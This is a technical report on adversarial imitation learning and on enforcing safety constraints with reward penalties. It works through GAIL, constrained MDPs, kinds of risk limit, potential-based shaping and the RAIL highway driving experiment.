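# Enforcing Constraints in Adversarial Imitation Learning with Reward Penalties

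## How a policy learns to imitate from a discriminator

Adversarial imitation learning methods train a program to act like an expert, using recordings of the expert instead of a stated goal. They train two neural networks together, a policy that chooses actions and a discriminator that learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's. The policy earns more reward the more its behaviour resembles the expert's, according to the discriminator's output. Researchers have used this approach for simulated walking robots and models of human drivers, and *TAD* (2026) applies it to robot policies that act on camera images and language instructions.

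The reward measures only how closely the policy's behavior resembles the expert's. It contains no rule against hitting a pedestrian or leaving the road, so designers who need such a rule often subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the policy breaks it. Whether that works depends a good deal on the imitation reward, which, unusually, keeps changing during training.

### States, actions and occupancy

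Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used in these methods, treats a task as a sequence of decisions. At each time step, the world is in some state s, the policy π picks an action a with probability π(a|s), and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and a. Each state-action pair has a numerical reward, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count less toward this total. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

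Suppose a car approaches a van parked in its lane. On the first step, the car drives towards the van. On the second step, it can steer round the van, brake, or drive on and hit it. The car then stays in the resulting state forever, either travelling along the open road, waiting behind the van, or resting against it. The expert always steers round. A half-trained policy steers round with probability 0.8, brakes with probability 0.1, and hits the van with probability 0.1.

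The occupancy measure ρ_π(s,a) is how often policy π visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

ρ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ, which some papers leave out, makes the values add up to 1. With γ = 0.9, the first step contributes 0.1 of the total, the second 0.09, and all later steps together 0.81.

| What the car does | Expert's occupancy | Policy's occupancy |
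|---|---|---|
| Approaches the van | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Steers round it | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Travels along the open road | 0.81 | 0.648 |
| Brakes and waits | 0 | 0.09 |
| Hits the van and rests against it | 0 | 0.09 |

The expected discounted total of any reward is the sum of ρ_π(s,a) times the reward over all state-action pairs, divided by 1 − γ. Policies with similar occupancy measures therefore collect similar totals, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this as the reason for matching them. The occupancy measure also determines the policy, because the probability of an action in a state is the occupancy of that pair divided by the total occupancy of the state. In the table, the second step has a total occupancy of 0.09 and steering there has 0.072, so the probability of steering is 0.072 / 0.09 = 0.8.

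### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to imitate, does not use occupancy. It trains a network by supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state, and never runs the policy during training. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that this can lead to compounding error. A policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one mistake may lead to states that no demonstration covers. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 mistakes, whereas independent errors would give 0.1. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that a logarithmic loss reduces the growth to linear when the expert is deterministic and the same policy, from a class that contains the expert's,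 is used at every time step. For continuous actions such as steering angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system. Adversarial imitation instead trains the policy on the states it reaches itself.

### The objective and one round of training

Most later methods build on GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). The meaning of the discriminator's output D(s,a) varies between papers. In this report, D is the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. Ho and Ermon use the opposite convention, and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) uses one convention for its objective and the other for its rewards. The difference matters because a reward formula copied from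 the opposite convention without adjustment trains the policy to act unlike the expert.

With ρ_E for the expert's occupancy measure, and sums over all state-action pairs, the GAIL objective is

V = Σ ρ_E(s,a) log D(s,a) + Σ ρ_π(s,a) log(1 − D(s,a)) − λH(π)

Discriminator training raises V and policy training lowers it. H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, and λ ≥ 0 sets how strongly training favours randomness. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on all but one of their tasks.

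One round of training has four steps.

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs it visits. These recordings are the rollouts.
2. Update the discriminator with a gradient step that raises D on pairs from the demonstrations and lowers it on pairs from the rollouts.
3. Compute a reward for every pair in the rollouts from the new D. In GAIL this is −log(1 − D).
4. Hold those rewards fixed and take one reinforcement-learning step, which makes an action more likely when large rewards followed it. GAIL uses trust region policy optimisation, an algorithm that caps how far the policy can move at once.

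Then the round starts again with the new policy, and the same pair may earn a different reward from the one it earned before.

GAIL took its discriminator from generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, designed for producing images and other data. In those networks the training gradient flows back through the discriminator into the generator. A driving policy's actions pass through a world that nobody may be able to differentiate, so GAIL hands the policy a plain number instead. (A designer can add another number to it, which is how penalties get in.)

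In Ho and Ermon's 2016 experiments on nine simulated control tasks, this loop needed few demonstrations, with recordings of about 50 state-action pairs each. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never passed 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning did better on one task, a simple reaching arm. However, according to Kostrikov and colleagues, GAIL needed up to 25 million steps of practice in the environment, compared with as few as 200 recorded steps from the expert.

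### The ideal discriminator

Suppose both occupancy measures stay fixed and the discriminator can take any value at any pair. The entropy term does not involve D, so maximising V splits into a separate small problem for each pair:

maximise ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D)

Setting the derivative to zero gives ρ_E/D = ρ_π/(1 − D), and hence

D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

The expression is concave in D, so this is a maximum. A pair that the expert and the policy visit equally often gets D = 1/2, and a pair that only the policy visits gets D = 0. Rearranging gives log D − log(1 − D) = log(ρ_E/ρ_π). The left-hand side is the logit, the discriminator's raw output before the sigmoid maps it to a value between 0 and 1. An ideal discriminator's raw output is therefore the logarithm of how often the expert visits a pair relative to the policy.

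Goodfellow and colleagues then substitute the ideal D into the objective. Without the entropy term, V becomes −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between ρ_E and ρ_π. That divergence measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. The best policy against an ideal discriminator therefore has ρ_π = ρ_E. Since the occupancy measure determines the policy, the learned policy matches the expert's in every state the expert ever reaches. Under these assumptions, if the expert never hits the van, the learned policy never hits it either, and a penalty would be unnecessary.

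### Turning D into a reward

Three formulas are common, and all increase with D. The table gives their ranges and values in the van example, using natural logarithms and the ideal discriminator.

| Reward | Range | Approaches (D = 0.50) | Steers round, or open road (D = 0.56) | Brakes, or hits the van (D = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0 to +∞ | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0 |
| log D | −∞ to 0 | −0.69 | −0.59 | −∞ |
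| log D − log(1 − D) | −∞ to +∞ | 0 | 0.22 | −∞ |

GAIL's −log(1 − D) is never negative, so the most a policy can lose by colliding is the reward it would have earned by doing something else. The second formula, log D, is never positive and has no lower bound. The third, from GAIL's successor adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), can be positive or negative and has no bound in either direction. The sign of the reward also biases training towards longer or shorter episodes when an episode can end early.

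The two formulas without a floor penalize braking as heavily as collisions, because the expert did neither. They would ban collisions outright only if the discriminator's output reached zero, making the penalty infinite, and a real network's output does not. Implementations often bound the reward as well. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) describes the usual method for the first formula, which replaces 1 − D with a small constant ε whenever 1 − D falls below ε, so that no reward exceeds log(1/ε).

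No reward formula has performed best in every case. For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents across ten control tasks. The AIRL reward did best when the demonstrations came from another trained agent, and −log(1 − D) did best when they came from people. For *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose new formulas and kept those that produced policies closest to the expert. The formula they selected outperformed the hand-made ones on test environments that were not part of the search.

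### Why spotless demonstrations are not enough

The argument for an exact copy assumed that ρ_E was known. Training uses only a finite set of recordings, which in a large environment omits almost every state-action pair. Ho and Ermon point out that matching the recordings exactly would confine the policy to the recorded pairs, only because the data is limited. A usable method needs a discriminator that generalises, giving fair scores to pairs near the demonstrations. But a car ten centimetres from the van is also in a state near that of a car touching it, and demonstrations without collisions don't show the discriminator where to separate the two.

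Training also stops short of an exact match, and a policy that closely matches the expert can still have a serious fault. A single time step accounts for at most 1 − γ of the occupancy. With γ = 0.99, a policy that scrapes a parked car at one time step in every episode, but otherwise drives exactly like the expert, differs from the expert in at most 1% of its occupancy. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL minimises, is then at most 1% of its largest possible value.

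In the van example, the policy brakes exactly as often as it crashes, and braking and crashing get identical scores under all three formulas. The discriminator receives no information about which one does harm. A trained network might score them differently, but only because one looks more like the recordings.

The discriminator may not keep giving collisions a low score. Once the policy stops colliding, neither the demonstrations nor the new rollouts contain a collision, so the formula for the ideal D gives zero divided by zero for collisions. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator does not need to be defined there. If a later update sends the car back towards the van, its first rewards depend on how the network extrapolates. Keeping old rollouts in the discriminator's training data, as Kostrikov and colleagues do to save practice time, should reduce the problem, but only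 for the kinds of collision the policy has already had.

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a driving network on 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving. They found that with pure imitation, the car could still get stuck behind a parked vehicle or collide with one. They noted that their data contained no real collisions, so the idea of avoiding them was only implicit and would generalise poorly. Their network learned by behavioural cloning, and compounding error partly explains these failures.

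Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, give evidence closer to the adversarial case. Using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, they compared cloning with MGAIL, a variant of GAIL that uses a differentiable simulator. MGAIL trains on its own rollouts, so it should suffer much less from compounding error. But its rate of collisions and road departures still rose substantially in the most difficult scenarios, which recordings of ordinary driving cover least.

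## What it means for a policy to satisfy a constraint

The discriminator can give the same score to braking behind the van and to hitting it, so the designer has to specify which is a violation. The usual way is to assign every state-action pair a cost c(s,a), which is zero for permitted behaviour and positive for a violation. This cost is separate from the imitation reward and, unlike that reward, stays the same throughout training. To determine which policies are acceptable, the designer also has to choose a limit on the cost, and a policy that meets one kind of limit can far exceed another.

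### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process is a sequential decision problem with a reward to maximise and one or more expected costs to keep below limits. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, treats the general case of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, which optimises one of them subject to limits on the others. In the notation used so far, the problem is

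maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ,aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ for every i

Here r would be the imitation reward. There might be one cost for collisions and another for leaving the lane, each with its own limit d. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They say this one is popular because it has the same form as the expected total reward. Algorithms that estimate and improve the expected total reward can therefore do the same for the expected total cost. Most methods that adjust a penalty during training try to satisfy a constraint of this kind.

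Like the expected reward, the expected cost is a weighted sum of occupancies divided by 1 − γ. The half-trained policy in the van example has an occupancy of 0.09 for hitting the van and resting against it. If every step in contact has a cost of 1, the expected cost is 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9. If only the impact has a cost of 1, the expected cost is 0.09, which is a 10% chance of a collision discounted by one step. The driving is the same in both cases, so a limit such as 0.1 means little until the designer has specified which steps incur a cost.

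### Four kinds of limit

Write C for the total cost of one episode, without discounting, and T for its last step.

| Constraint | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | P(c(sₜ,aₜ) > 0 for some t) = 0 | A violation never happens |
| Expected cost | E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ)] ≤ d | The average total cost is at most d |
| Probability of failure | P(c(sₜ,aₜ) > 0 for some t ≤ T) ≤ δ | At most a share δ of episodes contain a violation |
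| Tail risk | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d | The worst share α of episodes cost at most d on average |

The hard constraint is the expected-cost constraint with the limit d set to 0, because costs are never negative and so can average zero only if they are zero with probability 1. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, use this to apply standard algorithms to hard constraints. They accept a positive limit for costs such as wear or battery use, but argue that it makes no sense where any violation is a catastrophe. Most research nevertheless uses positive limits. On Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks, the usual limit is 25 per episode. If each violating step costs 1, a policy can violate the constraint for 25 steps in every episode and stay within the limit.

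In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) raise the same objection to expected-cost limits and bound the probability of failure instead. They call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if it stays in the safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ.

Tail risk needs two definitions. The value at risk, VaR_α(C), is the smallest number that the cost of an episode exceeds with probability at most α. The conditional value at risk, CVaR_α(C), is roughly the average cost of the episodes beyond that point. The exact formula also covers distributions with jumps:

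CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / α }

In this notation, α = 0.01 means the worst 1% of episodes. Some papers, including *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), use α for the remaining share, so the same case is α = 0.99.

Sootla and colleagues study a different requirement, that the total discounted cost of every episode stays within a budget d with probability 1. With d = 0, this is the hard constraint. With a positive budget, any episode may include some violation, but none may exceed d, whereas a limit on expected cost lets low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones. Costs can also offset one another across steps within an episode. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) prevents this by placing a separate limit on each step.

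### Two policies with the same average

Suppose policy A violates the rule for 50 steps in 0.1% of episodes, and policy B violates it for one step in 5% of episodes. Neither violates it in any other episode. Each violating step counts as 1, without discounting.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected violating steps per episode | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability of failure | 0.1% | 5% |
| Average in the worst 5% of episodes | 1 | 1 |
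| Average in the worst 1% of episodes | 5 | 1 |
| Meets a hard constraint | No | No |

An expected-cost limit cannot distinguish A from B. A 1% limit on the probability of failure admits A and rejects B, while a limit of 2 on the average cost in the worst 1% of episodes admits B and rejects A. If the average is taken over the worst 5% instead, the two policies have the same value. Which policy is preferable depends on the harm. If a violation means hitting a pedestrian, B is clearly worse because it hits one in every twentieth episode. If a violation means running a motor above its rated temperature for one step, A may be worse, because the motor may tolerate one such step but be destroyed by fifty.

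The expected number of violating steps does give a bound on the probability of failure. Wachi and colleagues derive it by adding up the chance of a violation at each step:

P(at least one violation) ≤ E[number of violating steps]

B fails in 5% of episodes, which is exactly the bound. For A, the bound is 50 times the actual failure rate. A designer who wants at most 1% of episodes to fail can therefore limit the expected count to 0.01, but this would exclude A, which fails in only 0.1% of episodes. Chen and colleagues prove that limiting the expected count instead of the failure rate never allows too many failures but can reduce reward, because it leaves fewer policies to choose from. The expected count equals the failure rate if the episode ends at its first violation, since the count is then 0 or 1.

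### Long episodes and discounting

A small chance of failure at each step adds up. If a policy has an independent 0.0001 chance of a violation at every step, the chance of at least one violation in 200 steps is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%. Over 10,000 steps it is 63%. To satisfy a hard constraint, a policy must have zero chance of a violation in every state it can reach. Many policy networks give every available action some probability, however small, so they cannot satisfy a hard constraint in a state where one of those actions is forbidden.

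Testing will not reveal such small chances reliably. Policy A has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 test episodes without a violation.

Discounting gives late failures little weight. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of one at the start. If each crash has a cost of 1, a policy that crashes at step 500 of every episode has an expected discounted cost of about 0.007, well under a limit of 0.05. A policy that crashes at the very start of 6% of episodes, and never otherwise, has an expected discounted cost of 0.06 and fails the same limit. The bound on the probability of failure therefore holds only for undiscounted counts. Discounting doesn't weaken a limit of exactly zero, because a discounted crash still has a positive cost.

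### States from which failure is unavoidable

A car travels at 20 metres per second towards a wall that it cannot steer around. Its brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second every second, so it needs v²/2a = 400/16 = 25 metres to stop. If the wall is 20 metres away, the car has not crashed and its cost is still zero, but even with full braking it will hit the wall about 1.4 seconds later at roughly 9 metres per second.

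Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, whose theorem on finite penalties rests on this distinction, use the viability kernel to describe it. The viability kernel is the set of states from which failure can still be avoided for ever. For a system without randomness and a set F of failure states, it is

K = { s : some policy, started from s, keeps the state outside F at every later time }

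For the car, K contains every combination of speed v and distance x for which v² ≤ 2ax. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives the same formula for its emergency-braking task. At 20 metres from the wall, the highest speed in K is about 17.9 metres per second. A hard constraint is achievable only if every starting state lies in K, and a policy then meets it by always keeping the state in K.

Whether a particular policy is safe from a given state is a narrower question. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) defines a policy's feasible set as the states from which that policy never violates a constraint. Suppose a policy always brakes at half force and needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. At that speed, a car 30 metres from the wall is outside this policy's feasible set but inside the viability kernel, since full braking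 would stop it in time.

The gap between the mistake and the crash also makes learning harder. Suppose the car passes the 25-metre mark at 20 metres per second and starts braking fully only at 20 metres. With the 0.1-second time step that *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses in its braking example, the cost comes about 16 steps after the last moment when the car could have stopped in time. Training has to attribute that cost to the earlier actions, even though the braking decisions just before the crash were good. A cost for leaving the kernel would be immediate, but the designer would first have to compute the kernel, as methods that restrict the policy's actions try to do. Hao and colleagues instead train a network to estimate the risk of future violations. On an emergency-braking problem, the boundary it learned followed the true one over most of the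 state space.

### Violations during training and after deployment

All these limits apply to a fixed policy, but training produces a series of policies. Wachi and colleagues therefore distinguish between algorithms that guarantee safety only once training has converged and those that also guarantee it during training. Wagner and colleagues aim only for a safe final policy and assume that training takes place in a simulator or another setting where violations do no damage.

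A policy can violate a constraint many times during training. GAIL needed up to 25 million environment steps on some tasks, and at a rate of 0.0001 violations per step, that would mean 2,500 violations. In a simulator, these violations use some computing time. They are also useful in adversarial imitation, because a policy learns from a penalty only by incurring it, and the discriminator is trained on the policy's collisions only if the policy has them. Training the same way on a real road would be unacceptable, no matter how safe the final policy was.

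Guarantees that cover training are often weaker than they sound. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) prove that if training starts from a safe policy, then with high probability every later policy stays close to satisfying the constraint. How close depends on the errors in the estimates used in training. If the constraint limits the probability of collision to 1%, for example, policies that exactly met the limit would still cause about 100 collisions over 10,000 training episodes. They used the method to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, though their practical version does not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

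A policy with zero violation may still crash if the limit allows some crashes and violation means the amount by which a policy exceeds that limit. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines violation this way. It proves that total violation during training stays below a bound that does not grow with the number of episodes, and that the policy returned at the end has zero violation.

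Some applications need a strict guarantee from the first step. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which covers constraints that hold even during training, gives planetary exploration and healthcare as examples. Where a simulator is available, *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends penalties during training, then a filter that blocks unsafe actions when the policy runs.

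### Risk-sensitive GAIL

A version of GAIL with a tail-risk limit already exists, and it is easy to mistake for a safety method. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, wanted a policy whose worst episodes are no worse than the expert's:

minimise E[C_π] subject to CVaR_α(C_π) ≤ CVaR_α(C_E)

C_π and C_E are the total costs of the policy and the expert under the expert's cost function. The algorithm does not know this function, so a discriminator supplies a substitute, as in GAIL. In each round, the algorithm runs the policy, estimates the value at risk, and updates the discriminator to widen the gap between policy and expert in mean cost plus λ times the CVaR. It then updates the policy to reduce the policy's mean cost plus λ times its CVaR. The worst fraction α of episodes count 1 + λ/α times as much as the others, which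 is about 2.7 times for α = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, the values Lacotte and colleagues used on two of their tasks. With λ = 0, the method reduces to GAIL.

They argue that the extra term is needed because close imitation on average does not ensure close imitation in the tail. They prove that when the Wasserstein distance (another measure of how much distributions differ) between two occupancy measures is at most ε, the gap in CVaR can still reach ε/α. For the worst 1% of episodes (α = 0.01), the gap can be as large as 100ε.

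In 2019, Lacotte and colleagues tested risk-sensitive GAIL on four simulated control tasks with added randomness and found that it improved results in the worst episodes. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the average reward in the worst 30% of episodes was 109 for GAIL, 208 for risk-sensitive GAIL and 294 for the expert. The improvement over an earlier risk-averse method was smaller, and it was statistically significant only when they averaged over the best ten of the last 100 policies.

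This constraint does not limit collisions, because its cost is an imitation cost, which is high where the policy looks unlike the expert and changes as the discriminator learns. In the van example, an episode that ends with the car waiting safely behind the van can fall into the worst tail just as easily as one that ends in a crash. The limit is also relative to the expert, so a policy that imitates a reckless expert may be as reckless. If the cost counted collisions and the expert never had one, the same inequality would be a hard constraint, because the policy's CVaR would have to be zero, which rules out any positive cost. In theory the discriminator could learn that cost function, but nothing in the demonstrations leads it to do so.

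In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argue that the method captures little of an expert's attitude to risk because it matches only the mean and one CVaR level. They also argue that a policy that depends only on the current state cannot always reproduce that attitude. An expert may drive more cautiously after a near miss, but such a policy has no record of the near miss. Their algorithms match the whole distribution of returns and let the policy depend on the reward collected so far, but they mostly assume a known reward and a small, finite set of states.

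A limit on tail risk can serve as a safety constraint if it applies to the violation itself. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) uses such a limit for a simulated drone that has to avoid unsafe regions. Its method extends behavioural cloning and has no discriminator. Let g be positive inside an unsafe region and negative outside it. If the tail risk CVaR_δ(g) ≤ 0, the drone is in an unsafe region with probability at most δ.

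## Adding a penalty to the imitation reward

The simplest way to use a cost is to subtract it from the imitation reward. After the discriminator has scored a state-action pair, the training program computes

r(s,a) = r_D(s,a) − w c(s,a)

where r_D is the imitation reward and w is the penalty weight. The rest of the training round stays the same, and the discriminator never receives the penalty. In the van example, GAIL's formula gave braking and hitting the van the same reward, 0. With a cost of 1 for each step of contact and w = 2, braking still earns 0 but each step of contact earns −2, so training now favours braking over crashing.

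This is reward augmentation. People sometimes call any added reward "reward shaping", but shaping in the strict sense cannot forbid anything.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers often add rewards to speed up learning, and these can backfire. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that has to reach a goal a few steps away. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. Going one step forward and one step back gives a total of 3 − 2 = 1, so without discounting the bicycle can collect more reward by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle learned to circle its starting point because training rewarded progress towards the goal but did not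 punish moving away.

The slides explain a result by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, who found a form of added reward that avoids this problem. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each move from s to s′:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back loses the 3 that the step forward gained. The same cancellation happens along any trajectory:

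Σₜ γᵗF(sₜ,sₜ₊₁) = [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel and the total depends only on the starting state. The added reward therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and does not change their ranking. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

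If a designer tries to discourage collisions this way, the potential might be −10 for a car in contact with the van and 0 for every other state, with γ = 0.9. Hitting the van then adds 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9 to the reward. Every later step of resting against the van adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = +1, and the discounted sum of those later rewards is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, which cancels the penalty for hitting it.

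If the episode ends at the crash, the car never regains the reward it lost there, and the shaping term acts as a penalty. To guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, the designer has to give every final state a potential of zero.

The cancellation doesn't depend on the original reward, so it holds in every round of adversarial imitation, even as the discriminator changes. If the best policy for the current imitation reward hits the van, the best policy for the shaped reward hits it too. Shaping also can't break a tie between braking and crashing. It can still make learning much faster, as Ng and colleagues found. In Q-learning with a table of value estimates, shaping has the same effect as adding Φ to the starting estimates, which training can later correct.

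A penalty therefore enforces a constraint only by changing which policy is best. If the expert never violates the constraint, the penalty doesn't change the ideal solution of the imitation problem, because the expert's own policy has zero divergence and zero cost. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2023) make this point about their driving method in *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop*, and argue that the penalty still adds a learning signal. With limited recordings and an imperfect discriminator, the highest-scoring policy in a given round may well include collisions, in which case the penalty changes the optimum. If the expert sometimes violates the constraint, the penalty pulls even an ideal learner away from the expert.

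### InfoGAIL

Li, Song and Ermon (2017) combined reward augmentation with GAIL in *InfoGAIL*. Their main aim was to separate different styles within one set of demonstrations, such as overtaking on the left and on the right. They added a designer's reward because a policy that only imitates can't be expected to do better than its expert, and because designers can often state a few rules even when they can't write a complete reward function. They trained the policy to minimise the GAIL objective plus −λ₀η(π), where η(π) is the expected total of the designer's reward and λ₀ is its weight.

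The designer's reward is added to the imitation reward in the policy's update, but it isn't used in the discriminator's. Where the two rewards conflict, the policy may imitate the expert less closely. Li and colleagues describe the method as adding incentives without interfering with imitation, which is true of the discriminator's update but may not be true of the policy's.

Their example of reward augmentation is a penalty for colliding or driving off the road, but their experiments in the racing simulator TORCS used positive rewards. For turning and overtaking, the car received a constant reward at every time step. A collision or a departure from the lane ended the episode, so the car lost all later rewards. If the constant reward is b and would otherwise continue forever, losing it has the same effect as a penalty of b/(1 − γ) when the episode ends. With b = 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty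 is 100. In an episode of fixed length, the loss shrinks as the end approaches, and a crash on the last step loses no reward.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues added a reward for speed. The car's average distance per run was 1,227 with the reward and 1,124 without it, compared with 1,204 for the human driver. Removing the store of earlier rollouts made a bigger difference, reducing the distance to 1,031. A car can cover more distance by driving faster as well as by crashing later, so these numbers don't show whether the reward prevented collisions.

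### RAIL's forbidden set and its penalties

*Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior Using Multi-Agent Reward Augmented Imitation Learning* (2019) introduces Reward Augmented Imitation Learning (RAIL), which adds penalties to the imitation reward when simulated cars collide, leave the road or brake hard. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues wanted realistic simulated drivers for testing self-driving cars. They started with PS-GAIL, a version of GAIL in which many cars share one policy and learn from one another's experience, but its cars still did these three things more often than the researchers wanted.

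The formal problem begins with a set U of forbidden state-action pairs and allows only policies that never choose one:

Π = { π : π(a|s) = 0 for every (s,a) in U }

Among these, RAIL looks for the best imitator:

minimise over π in Π, maximise over D: E_E[D(s,a)] − E_π[D(s,a)]

E_E and E_π are expected totals under the expert and the policy. D is a critic, a discriminator that outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability. It gives higher scores to pairs that look like the expert's.

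No policy can satisfy this hard constraint if it is taken literally. When a car is touching another car, every action is forbidden and would need probability 0, but the probabilities must add up to 1. The proof uses a more workable version, ρ_π(s,a) = 0 for every pair in U, which means the car never reaches such a state. Even this is possible only if every starting state lies in the viability kernel.

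The algorithm replaces the constraint with a penalty R:

minimise over π, maximise over D: E_E[D(s,a)] − E_π[D(s,a)] + R E_π[1_U(s,a)]

At each step, the policy's reward is D(s,a) − R·1_U(s,a). The cost function 1_U equals 1 on forbidden state-action pairs and 0 elsewhere, and R is the penalty weight.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried a binary penalty, which applies only once a penalized event occurs, and a smooth one, which starts earlier for two of the three events.

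| Event | Binary penalty | Smooth penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | R | R, with no warning zone |
| Off the road by at least 0.1 m | R | Rises from 0 to R, starting 0.5 m inside the road edge |
| Braking at 3 m/s² or more | R/2 | Rises from 0 to R/2 between 2 and 3 m/s² |

When several penalties apply at once, only the largest counts, so a car that is already off the road receives no additional penalty for hitting another vehicle.

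The penalties also add up over time. The simulator runs at ten steps per second, so 0.3 seconds of hard braking incurs a penalty of 3 × R/2 = 1.5R without discounting, more than a single step of contact. If training penalized a collision only once, a policy could get a higher return by crashing than by braking hard for long enough to avoid the crash. Penalizing every step of contact makes this less likely. It is therefore hard to infer the designer's priorities from the ratio of R to R/2 without knowing how long each event lasts.

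In *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) use a smooth penalty that starts before a violation occurs. They expected this to make it easier to identify, during training, which actions had led to a violation. The early penalty covers road edges and braking but not collisions, where the delay between a mistake and its penalty can be longest. It also doesn't depend on the car's speed or direction, so a car driving parallel to the edge 0.4 metres away is penalized, while a car 2 metres away and heading straight for the edge is not.

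### The highway experiment

For the 2019 experiment, Bhattacharyya and colleagues used recordings of traffic on Highway 101 in California. They trained on the first 15 minutes and tested on the following 30. They started each simulation from a recorded scene, replaced 100 of the vehicles with cars driven by the policy, and ran it for 20 seconds, or 200 steps. They trained three policies for each setting and kept the one that did best over 10,000 rollouts in the training environment.

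They searched for R between 0 and 5,000 and chose 2,000 for the binary penalty and 1,000 for the smooth one. With R = 1,000, a car braking at 2.5 m/s² receives a penalty of 250 per step. The effect of these penalties depends on their size relative to the imitation reward. According to the 2020 paper by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, training rescaled the critic's output to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the penalty was added after that step, the penalty for one collision was as large as 2,000 standard deviations of the imitation reward. How large a penalty has to be also depends on the discount factor and on how much reward a violation can bring.

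RAIL did better than PS-GAIL on every measure that the 2019 paper compares, although the paper shows the results in charts without stating the values:

- **Penalised events:** RAIL's cars had fewer collisions, drove off the road less and braked hard less often. The smooth penalty brought significant reductions in off-road driving and hard braking.
- **Position, speed and lane offset:** RAIL's cars stayed closer to the recorded cars throughout the 20 seconds, and the smooth penalty did better than the binary one.
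- **Lane changes, gaps between cars and the distribution of speeds:** All three were closer to those of human drivers, although no penalty referred to them.

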